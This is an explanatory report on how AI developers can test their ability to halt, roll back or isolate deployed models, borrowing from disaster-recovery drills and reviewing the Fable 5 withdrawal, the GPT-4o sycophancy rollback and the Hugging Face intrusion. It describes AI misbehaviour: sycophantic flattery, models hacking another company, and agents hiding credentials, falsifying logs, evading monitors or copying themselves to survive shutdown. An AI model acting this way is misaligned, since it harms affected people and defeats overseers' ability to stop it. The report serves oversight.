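# Testing whether an AI developer can stop its own systems: emergency-shutdown drills modelled on disaster-recovery tests

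## Disaster-recovery tests and the emergency stop of an AI system

In an emergency-shutdown drill, an AI developer practises stopping one of its own systems by switching it off, replacing it with an earlier version or cutting its access to the outside world. The method comes from disaster recovery, the plans and equipment an organisation uses to restore its computing after a failure such as a fire, a power cut or a break-in. Banks, hospitals and government agencies test these plans in stages, starting with a read-through, and a few go as far as switching off the live system. Like a bank that claims it can survive the loss of a data centre, a developer that claims it can stop its models in an emergency has to try it to find out whether it can. It is less clear that the same tests suit a developer, because disaster recovery is meant to keep a service running rather than to stop it.

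### The grades of testing

Names for the grades vary. MindMesh Academy's training material *DR Plan Testing Methods* lists five typical grades, from checklist review through tabletop exercise, simulation and parallel test to full-interruption test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists nearly the same set in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalogue of safeguards that federal agencies work from. An older NIST guide, *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (SP 800-84; Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), explains how to plan and run each kind of event. Another, *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (SP 800-34; Swanson, Bowen and colleagues, 2010), explains which systems warrant which kind.

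Grance and colleagues also distinguish exercises from tests. An exercise tries out people and their plan through discussion or simulation, while a test tries out equipment in conditions as close to daily work as the organisation can manage, and measures the result. By these definitions, the lower rungs of the ladder are exercises, and an organisation that has completed only those has not yet run a test.

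Packt's *Testing Incident Response, BCP, and DRP*, a published training text, describes a checklist review in which each member of the recovery team takes a copy of the plan and checks that it is up to date. The review takes a few hours of reading and can't break anything. It tests only the document, but this is still useful because documents go out of date quickly. *Running Disaster Recovery Plan Tabletop Exercises* (Simon, 2025) describes how a computing team at the University of Michigan reviewed plans it had kept since at least 2008. New plans had often been copied from old ones and lacked the same sections, and some writers had left out power, networking and the login system because these seemed too obvious to list.

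A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which the people responsible talk through a scenario without touching any system. A facilitator describes the emergency and asks who would do what. Grance and colleagues say one lasts two to eight hours and takes a month or more to plan, or three months if it is large. The Missouri Office of Administration calls tabletops the least costly kind of exercise and wants them done before more elaborate ones. Tabletops exercise judgement and reveal where people hold different beliefs about the same machine. When the Michigan team imagined an intruder in its data centre, nobody in the room could say for certain what the emergency power-off button did. "We know what we think happens," Simon writes, but the facilities department might know otherwise. The team left the question to answer later, since discussion could do little more to settle it.

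In a simulation, which Grance and colleagues call a functional exercise, people carry out their actual duties in a mock environment. It lasts from several hours to several days, and design starts three to six months ahead. Staff in a separate room send in injects, which are new pieces of information that change the situation. In one of the guide's examples, the van carrying the backup tapes is stuck in traffic and will arrive three hours late. Other staff play the police, the public or whichever outside body the plan depends on. The exercise shows whether the written steps work when people follow them and whether those people have the right tools. It requires mostly staff time, and the live system is not at risk as long as the mock environment is separate from it.

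In a parallel test, the organisation starts its standby, or a copy of the system, and runs it while the live system keeps working. This tests the backups, the spare machines and the staff who have to get them running, and it needs enough capacity to run two systems at once. MindMesh Academy rates the disruption as low, which is right as long as the copy cannot write to live databases or send messages to real customers. The test doesn't show how the standby behaves when everybody depends on it.

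A full-interruption test settles that, because the team actually switches off the live system and moves the work across. Switching work from a failed or stopped system to a standby is called failover. If the standby fails too, the test causes a real disaster, so senior managers have to agree to it beforehand. Grance and colleagues add that the test director and every member of the test team should be able to end it immediately. They also observe that teams sometimes use a look-alike system instead of the live one, especially if they aren't highly confident that the test will succeed. This is prudent, but it means that organisations with weaker plans tend to run less demanding tests.

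More demanding tests are recommended less often. Purdue University's *Cybersecurity Continuity of Operations Plan Testing Policy*, a template for other organisations to fill in, suggests a desktop test every quarter, but a structured walk-through and an integrated exercise only once a year each. Swanson and colleagues base the type of test on how much harm an outage would do. A tabletop exercise is enough for a low-impact system, while a moderate-impact system needs a functional exercise with some recovery from backup. A high-impact system needs a full-scale exercise that includes failover to another site and a return to a known state.

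### Recovery objectives

A disaster-recovery team uses two targets to judge whether it has passed a test. The recovery time objective is the longest a system can stay down before the harm becomes unacceptable. The recovery point objective is the moment before the failure to which the organisation must be able to restore its data, which sets how much recent work it is prepared to lose.

In Simon's example of a recovery time objective, replacement hardware takes two days to set up and the data takes another four to restore, so no manager can promise an outage shorter than six days. The business must either accept six days or pay for a faster design. If backups run at midnight and the system fails at three in the afternoon, fifteen hours of work are lost. That loss is within a recovery point objective of one day but far exceeds an objective of one hour, however fast the machines come back.

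### How a deployed model runs

A language model is stored as a set of files containing its weights, the many numbers adjusted during training. The files do nothing until a computer loads them. To serve the public, a developer copies the weights onto many machines with specialised chips, usually in more than one building. Each machine or group of machines answers requests on its own, so what users think of as one model is many identical copies. Some software distributes incoming requests among the copies, and other software typically starts a new copy when one crashes.

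Requests reach those copies by several deployment routes, or ways a model gets to its users. The most visible is the developer's own app. Other companies build products that send requests through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another, and the users of those products may not know which model they are using. Cloud partners, the large computing firms that sell access to models alongside their other services, may hold the weights on machines they operate themselves, and in that case the developer has to ask the partner to shut the model down. The developer's own staff also use models, sometimes ones the public has not seen.

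Agents make an AI system harder to stop. An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly, passes the model's output to tools such as a web browser or a command line, and feeds the results back in until the task ends. The program can run on the developer's machines or on a customer's. To be useful, it must hold the passwords, keys and tokens that let it read mail, change code or spend money. If the developer withdraws the model, the agent gets no further instructions from it, but these credentials remain valid. Anything the agent has already started also keeps running, such as a scheduled job, a rented server, or a second agent that uses another company's model.

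### Halt, rollback and isolation

Halting a system means stopping the model or its agents from running. Rollback means replacing a deployed model or setting with an earlier version, so that users still have a model to use. The setting might be the standing instructions sent with every request or a filter on the answers. Isolation leaves the system running but cuts its access to networks, tools, credentials or users. A stop control is any mechanism by which people or software do one of these things. A large developer will have many, because each route needs its own.

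Which method to use depends on the problem. If an update made a chatbot give worse medical advice, rollback fixes it and most users will hardly notice. If an agent is breaking into someone else's network, rollback is too slow and may not help, since the agent could continue with the older model. The developer then has to choose between halting and isolation. Halting is more certain to work, but it can erase the contents of the machines' memory, which investigators will want. Isolation preserves that evidence, but it contains the agent only if someone has found and cut every connection.

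### Where the comparison fails

Disaster recovery is meant to keep a service going, whereas an emergency stop is meant to end one. The tests recommended in the NIST guides reflect the first aim. Swanson and colleagues want a contingency test to cover notification, recovery from backup on other equipment, connectivity, performance on that equipment, and the restoration of normal operations. They recommend an emergency master shutdown switch as a precaution, along with generators, smoke detectors and waterproof containers for backup media, but they don't include using the switch among the things to test. The exercise handbook from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, has a similar list of things to test, which starts with notification and ends with the smooth resumption of normal operations.

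The guides' grading has the same slant. Swanson and colleagues call for harder exercises where an outage would do more damage. An experimental agent that a dozen researchers use inside an AI company might have broad access to the company's code, but it would rank low by this criterion because nobody outside would notice if it disappeared for a week. It would need only a tabletop exercise, even though it may be the system the company most needs to be able to stop. A developer that copies the federal scheme without changing the criterion will therefore drill hardest on its popular products and hardly at all on its riskiest internal systems.

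Good continuity engineering can also work against a stop. Software that restarts crashed copies will restart copies that somebody killed on purpose, unless the stop control reaches that software as well. Customers' programs retry failed requests, and some switch to another route. In a disaster-recovery test, all of this counts as success. Partial success can also be worth less in a stop than in a recovery. A bank that restores nine-tenths of its service in an hour has done fairly well, but a developer that halts nine-tenths of its agents in that time may have achieved very little if the rest hold the credentials that matter.

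NIST's catalogue includes an optional control for disabling a system automatically when it detects certain violations, including serious software errors that could endanger people. NIST tells organisations in the accompanying note to consider whether this conflicts with their continuity requirements, but it doesn't tell them how to resolve the conflict, and few of them have to. FedRAMP's *Incident Response*, a page of rules from the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, lists the control with no further guidance and no baseline (the set of controls that a provider must meet), although the control just before it has one.

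Rollback is the part of an emergency stop that disaster-recovery tests fit well. Like failover, it moves work from one system to another, and users expect the gap to be short, so a recovery time objective makes sense for it. The developer can start the fallback model, measure it and time the switch, just as a bank would with a spare data centre. But while a good standby copies the original as closely as possible, a fallback model is useless if it shares the original's fault. The Michigan team met this problem in its first scenario, where an imaginary attacker had got into the cluster that ran all its virtual machines. If the attacker had waited for the older backups to expire, every remaining copy would have been suspect and the team would have had to rebuild everything from scratch. A developer has the same problem if a flaw entered training before the oldest version it can still serve.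 The recovery point has to be the last version without the flaw, and nobody may know which version that is.

Halting and isolation have little to do with failover and are closer to incident response, the branch of security work that deals with intruders. NIST's catalogue includes a control for reconfiguring systems during an attack, by changing router rules and access lists to isolate components and limit the damage, and NIST asks organisations to set specific time frames for doing so. The suitable measure is time to halt, which runs from the first sign of trouble to confirmation that the system has stopped. A recovery time objective instead covers the period from an outage to the return of service, so a team could do very well on one and badly on the other.

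With those reservations the ladder can still serve. The table pairs each grade with an AI counterpart.

| Grade | In disaster recovery | For an AI developer | What remains untried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist review | The team reads the plan against current systems and contacts | Staff check the list of deployment routes, stop controls and people on call | Whether any control works |
| Tabletop exercise | Managers and engineers talk through an outage | They talk through a misbehaving model and decide whether to halt it, roll it back or isolate it | Every technical step |
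| Simulation | Staff carry out recovery steps in a mock environment | Operators revoke dummy credentials and stop practice agents while injects arrive | Live permissions and real scale |
| Parallel test | The standby runs beside the live system | The fallback model runs beside the live one, or engineers halt a copy of the service while the original serves users | The effect on users, and any copies that partners run |
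| Full-interruption test | The live system goes off and the standby takes the work | The developer halts, rolls back or isolates the live model, on one route or on all | A system that does not behave as the operators expect |

The parallel test changes most when adapted to emergency shutdown. A disaster-recovery team starts a copy of the system to check that it runs, whereas a team rehearsing a shutdown needs to check that the copy stops. The
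 team will therefore want the copy to have the automatic restarts and busy agents that make the real system hard to stop.

### Five respects in which a drill can be realistic

A drill's grade is only a rough guide to its realism. It is more useful to assess five aspects separately, because a drill can be realistic in some and entirely unrealistic in others.

A drill has real decision-makers when the people who would have to order the stop take part themselves. At Michigan the managers of each service played themselves, but colleagues stood in for the Dean's Office and the central network team. Stand-ins are fine for finding gaps in a plan, but using them doesn't test whether the actual dean would agree to take 130 websites offline. Grance and colleagues suggest that senior and operational staff practise separately first, then together to check their coordination. The equivalent at an AI developer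 is an executive who has to give up revenue on an engineer's word.

In a drill on real systems, staff send the shutdown command to the machines that serve users, using the permissions and tools they would have in a real emergency. A practice environment can differ from the live one in small ways that matter, such as an expired password or a partner's cluster that nobody copied into it.

Stopping a live system doesn't necessarily test the shutdown under real load, because a team can do it at four in the morning, when hardly anyone is using the system. Grance and colleagues advise against disruptive tests at peak hours. The advice is sound, but when the system is quiet, fewer agents are in the middle of tasks, fewer customers' programs are retrying, and the fallback model has less traffic to handle.

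A drill is a real surprise only if the people who respond don't know it is coming. Purdue University recommends announced tests first, so that teams can practise, and unannounced ones later, because these measure more accurately how a team works under pressure. A drill of any grade can be a surprise. For example, an organiser can phone the person on duty at midnight and ask who has authority to halt the model, without touching any machine.

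Disaster recovery has the least to offer on the last point, a system that really misbehaves. NIST recommends deliberate disruption, in which an organisation disables its own components, throttles its network or alters privileges to see what fails. But a disabled server does not hold spare credentials, start new processes or report a task as stopped while part of it is still running. An AI agent could do any of these, through an ordinary bug or for worse reasons, so a drill on a well-behaved agent shows only that the stop controls work when nothing interferes with them.

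## Listing what has to stop and setting the time limits

Before anyone can choose a grade of drill, the developer has to know what the drill should stop, who can stop it and how long they may take. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, November 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists what a person ordering a shutdown needs to find out: where the incident is coming from, which intervention would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that intervention and how to contact them, and how to verify the result. A developer can answer most of these questions in advance, and the answers make up the list that a drill tests. The list needs a separate line for each stop control on each deployment route, because the person who can block a customer in the developer's own app may be unable to block the same customer at a cloud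 partner.

Feldgoise and colleagues sort the controls by intervention level, from chips and buildings up to the software and communications through which an AI system acts. They call whoever has technical control at a given level the intervention owner, who need not be the developer. Actions at the same level can vary widely in scope. A network engineer can block one internet address or many, and a data-centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building. So the list has to record the scope of each action as well as its level.

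The earlier *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes five kinds of correction that a developer could apply to a model already in use: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often anyone can call the model, limits on its capabilities, bans on certain uses, and shutdown. It covers models that developers serve through an API, so the developer could make most of these corrections alone. CSET's levels put more emphasis on switches that belong to other companies, which a developer's own drill is more likely to leave out.

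### From one account to the power supply

The table lists the controls from narrowest to broadest. Their owners will differ between developers, and a real list would give names and telephone numbers.

| Stop control | Who can operate it | What else stops | Can staff undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account | The developer's security or abuse team | The customer's honest work, including any product that runs on the account | Yes, within minutes |
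| One tool or capability | The developer's engineers, or the customer if the tool runs on its machines | Every honest task that needs the tool | Yes, though some tasks will have broken off midway |
| One model version | The developer's on-call engineers, plus each cloud partner for its own copies | Products that customers tuned to that version | Yes, if the developer keeps both versions ready to serve |
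| All agents | The developer for agents it hosts, customers for the rest | Scheduled jobs and long tasks | Partly, because people have to sort out the unfinished work |
| A whole model | The developer, plus each cloud partner | Every product that depends on the model | Yes, but reloading takes time and the contents of memory are gone |
| Network | Network engineers, the data-centre operator, internet providers | Everything else on the same connection, possibly including the responders' own access | Yes, once responders trust what is behind it |
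| Machines | The data-centre operator or cloud partner | Other models and other customers on the same hardware | Usually, without the contents of memory |
| Power | The building's operator, or a utility under a legal order | Everything in the building | Slowly, and some equipment may not come back |

Some controls can stop something smaller than an account. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, from Axios, describes Agent Kill Switch, made by MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce. An operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and it then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft promises that the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, and a buyer should list that promise as something to test. Even if a block on an account holds, the person behind it can open another.

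Limiting how often customers can prompt a model doesn't stop anything, but it can give the developer more time to respond. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a developer that raises the number of prompts customers may send each hour, which makes long-running agents practical for the first time. Some of these agents are then used in a campaign to destabilise a small country. The developer restores the old limit for everyone except customers it approved beforehand, such as emergency services. This exemption protects people who depend on the model, but in a second scenario attackers have tools good enough to hack into approved accounts, so the developer withdraws the model from everyone. The list should therefore show which customers each control exempts, and a drill should include at least one scenario in which the developer has to cut them off too.

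Controls on capabilities include filtering a model's answers, limiting how much text it can take into account, and blocking its access to a browser or other programs. Engineers can usually change these settings quickly. O'Brien and colleagues also list removing a dangerous capability by further training, which takes too long to help during an emergency. They point out that a developer may have to withdraw several versions of a model at once if it can't tell whether an older one has the same fault.

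Stopping all agents may be harder than stopping the whole model, because a customer's agent sends API requests much like those from any other program. The developer has to either recognise the agent's own program, called the harness, or disable tool use for everybody. Feldgoise and colleagues include blocking harnesses among the measures that could stop a malicious user of a commercial model. Stopping an agent that has escaped from a contained environment without the developer's knowledge may require a combination of broader switches, with several owners acting together.

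Several proposed hardware controls don't yet exist in a form that a developer could drill. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes kill switches on chips and limits on the connections between them. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* reports a related idea from Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, in which each data-centre chip would stop working unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which someone has to act to stop the machines. A fault in the signal could also stop every chip that depended on it.

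Broad controls do more collateral damage. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries a shutdown could lead to loss of life or serious economic harm, and they want developers to define fallback options for customers in advance. The warning has become more pressing since 2023. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) describes AI as rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning of American critical infrastructure. So for each broad control, the list should name the customers who can't safely lose the service and the fallback model or manual procedure they would use instead. It should also mark the few irreversible measures. O'Brien and colleagues count decommissioning as a form of shutdown, and it can include deleting data or physically destroying equipment. A team can rehearse the decision to delete or destroy something, but it should practise doing so only on copies.

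### Why cutting the electricity is a weak backstop

Unplugging an AI system may be enough to stop it at a single site. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial" because "you literally unplug a cable", but he called a global cutoff almost impossible. Stopping a system also depends heavily on whether the people who control the building are willing to act.

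*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, examined whether the US government could cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. It concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do so swiftly within the law. If private firms don't act voluntarily, the government would realistically have to go through the courts.

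The paper places grid disconnection at the top of a six-rung ladder. Below it are monitoring, voluntary network disconnection with credential revocation, model shutdown by the developer, facility shutdown by the operator, and compelled network disconnection. Monitoring fails if the system conceals its activity, and revocation fails if the agent holds credentials that no human knows about. The developer can't shut down copies on infrastructure it doesn't control. A data-centre operator may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and compelled network disconnection requires many private firms to block every path.

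Their main example, an invented scenario, shows how several rungs could fail together. A mid-sized firm licenses a developer's model, trains it further for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented data-centre capacity. The licence gives the developer no control over the resulting agent. None of these business arrangements is unusual. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and creates new credentials for itself. It also gives the firm falsified logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

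Colgan and colleagues identify five failure modes that could undermine an order to cut the power, including the difficulty of physically locating the agent, backup power at the site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. The agent is hard to locate partly because running a model takes far less computing than training one, so the sites that could run it are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it. Heatmap News explains in *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) that power grid rules make no provision for suddenly disconnecting an industrial facility in such an emergency. A court order might eventually force the disconnection, but the agent could have copied itself elsewhere by then.

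Backup power is a more familiar engineering problem, since data centres install it to survive the loss of the grid. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which it kept data centres running after their grid connection failed. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) describes how large groups of data centres dropped three gigawatts of demand within seconds from PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern United States. Some future sites may have no grid connection to cut. *Clean energy's role in the AI transformation* (Haq, 2026) cites data showing that by October 2026 data-centre developers had proposed more than 115 gigawatts of off-grid gas plants, though these were only proposals.

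The white paper analyses American law and institutions, and nobody has tried such an order. It also concerns compulsion by the government, whereas a developer that owns its building can switch off its own machines without asking a court, and one that rents can write the right to an emergency stop into its contract. The list's entry for power should therefore name the building's operator, not the utility. It should also cover the generators and batteries, because opening the main breaker may only start them.

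### What a developer's drill cannot reach

Even with a good list, a developer cannot stop every system. If it has published a model's weights, it can remove the files from its website and ask others to do the same, but anyone who has already downloaded them can keep running the model. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their scheme because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable. A drill that includes an open-weight model can test only the service the developer itself runs.

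Other parties may also have copies of a closed model. A cloud partner may cooperate in stopping them, but a company with a private licence may have no duty to, and a thief won't. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend that developers keep control over access, take special care where partners hold the weights, and use contracts to establish their right to restrict a model. If a contract gives the developer that right, the developer should list the partner's stop control and include the partner in the drill. If not, it should record the copies as outside its control, so that nobody later assumes a successful drill covered them.

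Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done. It may have sent messages, moved money, deleted files or given another account access to a server. Each of these actions has to be repaired separately, often by someone outside the company, and some can't be repaired. Even if the stop works perfectly, the amount of damage left depends on how long the agents ran.

### Adding up the time to halt

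The time to halt has five parts:

time to halt = detection + triage + decision + execution + verification

Detection runs from the first sign of trouble, which may be an unread line in a log, until an alert reaches a person or program able to respond. In triage, responders work out whether the alert is real and which systems it concerns. In the decision stage, someone with the necessary authority chooses which stop controls to use. Execution runs from that person's order until the controls have taken effect. Verification then runs until the team has confirmed that they have.

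Suppose that a developer runs 2,000 agents and that each takes one action a minute. All the figures in this example are invented. Detection takes 20 minutes, triage 15, the decision 30, execution 10 and verification 15:

20 + 15 + 30 + 10 + 15 = 90 minutes

A drill in which an engineer waits for a signal and then presses the switch tests only 10 of the 90 minutes. Halving that part would reduce the total only to 85 minutes, while halving the decision time would reduce it to 75. If the agents keep working at their normal rate until the team confirms the stop, they take 2,000 × 90 = 180,000 actions. Many would probably stop sooner, during execution, but the team can't be sure which ones until verification ends.

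Developers have tried to shorten the time people spend on triage and decision. According to Axios, OpenAI overhauled its response system after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Under the new rule, responders must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, so pausing is now the default when they are unsure. In the invented example, this would cut triage and decision from 45 minutes to at most 30, for a total of at most 75 minutes and 150,000 actions. OpenAI's stated goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues. With no triage or decision, the total in the example would fall to 45 minutes and 90,000 actions.

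An automatic stop can interrupt honest work if a false alarm triggers it before anyone has checked the alarm. O'Brien and colleagues favour automatic triggers where failures develop quickly, and manual ones where people need to deliberate or the automatic system has missed the problem. A developer can combine the two. If an alert automatically slowed all 2,000 agents to one action every ten minutes, they would take 40,000 actions during detection and another 14,000 in the remaining 70 minutes. The total would be 54,000 actions instead of 180,000, without anyone having to make decisions faster.

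Detection time is the hardest part to estimate. OpenAI told Axios that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, which suggests how long a late alert can delay a shutdown. Axios also reports tests in which Anthropic's monitoring had ten chances to catch each of 40 simulated attacks. It missed half of them all ten times and caught only eight every time. The time to halt has no upper limit for an attack that the monitoring never catches, so an average over only the successful detections will look much better than the truth. A drill report should give the number of missed attacks next to the average.

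To set a time limit, the developer can work backwards from the damage it is prepared to accept. The allowable time is the number of tolerable actions divided by the number taken each minute. If the developer in the example could check and reverse at most 20,000 actions, it would have ten minutes:

20,000 ÷ 2,000 = 10 minutes

Detection alone takes 20, so speeding up the switch or the decision would not be enough to meet the limit. The developer would need faster detection, fewer agents, or agents that can't take harmful actions without approval. Counting actions is crude, since one transfer of money can matter more than ten thousand web searches. A separate limit for each kind of system is better, with the shortest limits for agents that can take irreversible actions. For a chatbot that has started to give slightly worse answers, a day may be acceptable.

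### Writing a pass criterion

Before the drill, the developer should write down the criterion for success, specifying when the clock starts, which systems must stop on which routes, how long the team has, and what evidence will count. The developer should also specify what has to keep working, such as the fallback model for a hospital. "The team shut the model down successfully" is a poor criterion because almost any outcome could satisfy it.

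Proving that nothing is still running takes the most care. A control panel may show zero agents only because it has lost contact with them. In the scenario by Colgan and colleagues, the agent falsifies the logs its owner relies on, so the evidence should come from records that the agents can't alter and from people who didn't operate the switch. These people can send a test request down every route to check that it fails, try each revoked credential, look for the model's processes on the machines, and compare network traffic and cloud bills with what they would expect from an idle system. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* includes a measure for classifying a data centre's workload from external measurements, which could provide a check that doesn't depend on the software inside.

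The team also has to wait after the stop before counting what is still running, because automatic restarts can take a few minutes and an immediate count could miss them. Even a half-hour wait won't reveal a job that an agent has scheduled for midnight, so staff have to search for scheduled jobs too.

For the invented service, a usable criterion might read as follows:

> Within 45 minutes of the first planted sign of trouble, all 2,000 agents stop on all three routes. Test requests fail on every route, and every credential on the list stops working. For the next 30 minutes, independent observers find no running process, new server or pending job belonging to the agents. The two hospital customers can reach their fallback throughout. Any agent the team cannot account for counts as running.

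The timekeeper should record the five parts separately, so that a team that misses the limit can see which parts took longest. The last sentence of the criterion requires a complete register of agents from before the drill, which some developers may find they don't have. If the team can account for only 1,988 of the 2,000 agents, it has failed and has to look for the other twelve. It has still failed if all twelve turn out to have crashed the day before.

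## What real shutdowns and rollbacks have shown

Since late 2024, AI developers and a cloud company have had to withdraw, roll back or repair live systems at short notice. Enough clock times are public to treat these events as unplanned tests. No pass criteria had been set, and because nobody was assigned to keep time, the times come from incident reports, status pages, journalists and, in one case, a script that a customer left running. The time to halt can therefore be divided only roughly into its five parts. But unlike most drills, the events involved real managers and real systems, and most also involved real customers.

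### Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer of these safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted security partners. Anthropic had withdrawn both versions from all users by the night of Friday 12 June.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces the withdrawal to Amazon researchers who found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and on Thursday Amazon's chief executive also told the Treasury Secretary. Accounts of Friday morning differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, an official said the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. In a Politico interview quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the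 White House's export controls on Anthropic*, another official described the eventual export controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours". But Herrera and Nolan's source on the Anthropic side recalled no earlier sign that the government saw a national security threat.

The accounts agree more closely on events from 1 pm Eastern Time. Axios's source at Anthropic said the government telephoned then and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. Officials may have made requests that morning that Anthropic did not take as an order. Herrera and Nolan describe the demand as a choice between fixing the flaw and removing the models, which would have left something to negotiate. Both models were still running when the deadline passed at 2:30 pm.

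The written order arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). This is the most precise time reported, and it is consistent with Herrera and Nolan's "just after five" and Axios's "about 5:30". The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, wherever they were, and Anthropic's own foreign employees were included. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Without a stop control as narrow as the order, Anthropic cut off every user, including Americans.

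The best evidence of when access ended comes from a customer, the software developer and blogger Willison (2026). He still had Fable in Anthropic's app and coding tool at 9:01 pm. He then ran a script that sent the model a greeting through the API about once a minute. The model answered the thirty-sixth greeting just before 9:58 pm, and the thirty-seventh failed at 9:59 pm with a message recommending an older model, Opus 4.8. This agrees with the journalists' estimate of about 10 pm.

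Anthropic's status page announced the suspension well before the API cut off access. IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), a copy of the company's notice, has a timestamp that appears to be in UTC and corresponds to 8:50 pm Eastern, 69 minutes before Willison's request failed. Anthropic may have posted the notice when staff began the work, not when they finished. In a drill, an observer who relied on the notice would have recorded the shutdown as complete more than an hour early.

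Cloud partners had to act too. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces a notice, apparently from 9:26 pm, in which Amazon's cloud division said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access in all regions. The notice doesn't show when Amazon finished doing so.

Anthropic cut off API access almost nine hours after the telephone call and four hours and 38 minutes after the letter. The public record doesn't show when an executive gave the order to staff. If the order came at about the same time as the status notice, triage and decision took seven hours and 50 minutes, and execution took 69 minutes. If it came earlier, execution took longer. Deciding still probably took the longest, since Anthropic spent much of the day arguing with officials that other models could do the same things. A developer might have decided much sooner if its own security team had asked for the stop.

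The event is therefore poor evidence of how fast Anthropic can withdraw a model when it wants to. An earlier request may be a better guide, though nobody has published times for it. Herrera and Nolan's source said that some weeks before, the government had asked Anthropic to cut off one telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and that Anthropic did so quickly. That request affected one customer, Anthropic was willing to comply, and far less revenue was at stake.

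Customers handled the cut-off differently. GitHub suspended Fable the same day across Copilot, its family of coding assistants, and left the other Claude models available (GitHub, 2026). At GitLab, another software-development platform, people who chose Fable got errors until engineers removed it from the company's services, though they could switch to another model by hand, according to GitLab's *Duo* (2026). Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) shows that the web-hosting company Netlify posted a notice about failing requests at 4:25 am Eastern, more than six hours after the API cut-off. Netlify marked the incident resolved on 15 June, more than two weeks before the model returned.

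Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, had a fallback model. Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026) records that customers' agents set to use Fable would run on Opus 4.8 instead. This was the best of these outcomes for continuity, but it would have been the wrong one if an agent had been misbehaving, because the agent could have carried on with the older model.

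The withdrawal also took a tool away from people doing defensive security work. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred executives asked the administration to lift the ban, arguing that coders and security teams needed the models to find and fix flaws. A halt that reduces risk for one group of users can increase it for another, and a drill scenario should make someone responsible for weighing those effects.

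Anthropic's documents show that the controls lasted 18 days and that the public went without Fable for 19. The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June. (*Fable's Return and Fallout* calls them government organisations, but Anthropic's wording is broader.) The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, starting with its own products, with the cloud partners to follow as quickly as possible.

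Fable came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that Anthropic had trained to screen requests. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before. A recovery test that checked only whether the model answered would have missed this change.

Anthropic withdrew a service from its users, which does not prove that every copy of the model stopped. Willison's script tested one account on one route and couldn't detect copies running inside Anthropic. Nobody has reported that the model did anything to keep itself available.

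### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

OpenAI's rollback of an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 took longer, although OpenAI wanted to do it and had a suitable earlier version. The update had made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI gave the times in a blog post the following month, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched early use and feedback for the next two days and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended.

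Late on Sunday, engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany each conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday they began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. The episode lasted about four days from the end of the release. Detection and triage took roughly half of that time, and the rollback took about a quarter.

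Before the clock started, some expert testers had felt that the new model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, because its automated evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. If the clock starts at the testers' comments instead, the delay in deciding matters much more. No monitoring tool would have shortened that delay, since the testers had already noticed the problem and others had judged their comments too weak a reason to wait.

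The change to the system prompt is worth copying in a drill because it was a quick, partial correction that reduced the harm while the slower rollback went ahead. If a test records only when the last user returned to the old version, its results will leave out the team's earlier fix.

OpenAI also had an easy choice of fallback model, because the previous version had been serving the public until a few days earlier and lacked the fault. The rollback is therefore little evidence of how OpenAI would handle a fault that earlier versions shared. OpenAI might also be able to finish a rollback in less than 24 hours. Moving users gradually is reasonable when the fault is excessive flattery, but an agent attacking a hospital would justify a faster switch, even if it caused some instability.

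### OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal test of their hacking ability broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its initial disclosure that Hugging Face's security team and agents had detected and stopped the activity on their own infrastructure before the two companies exchanged information.

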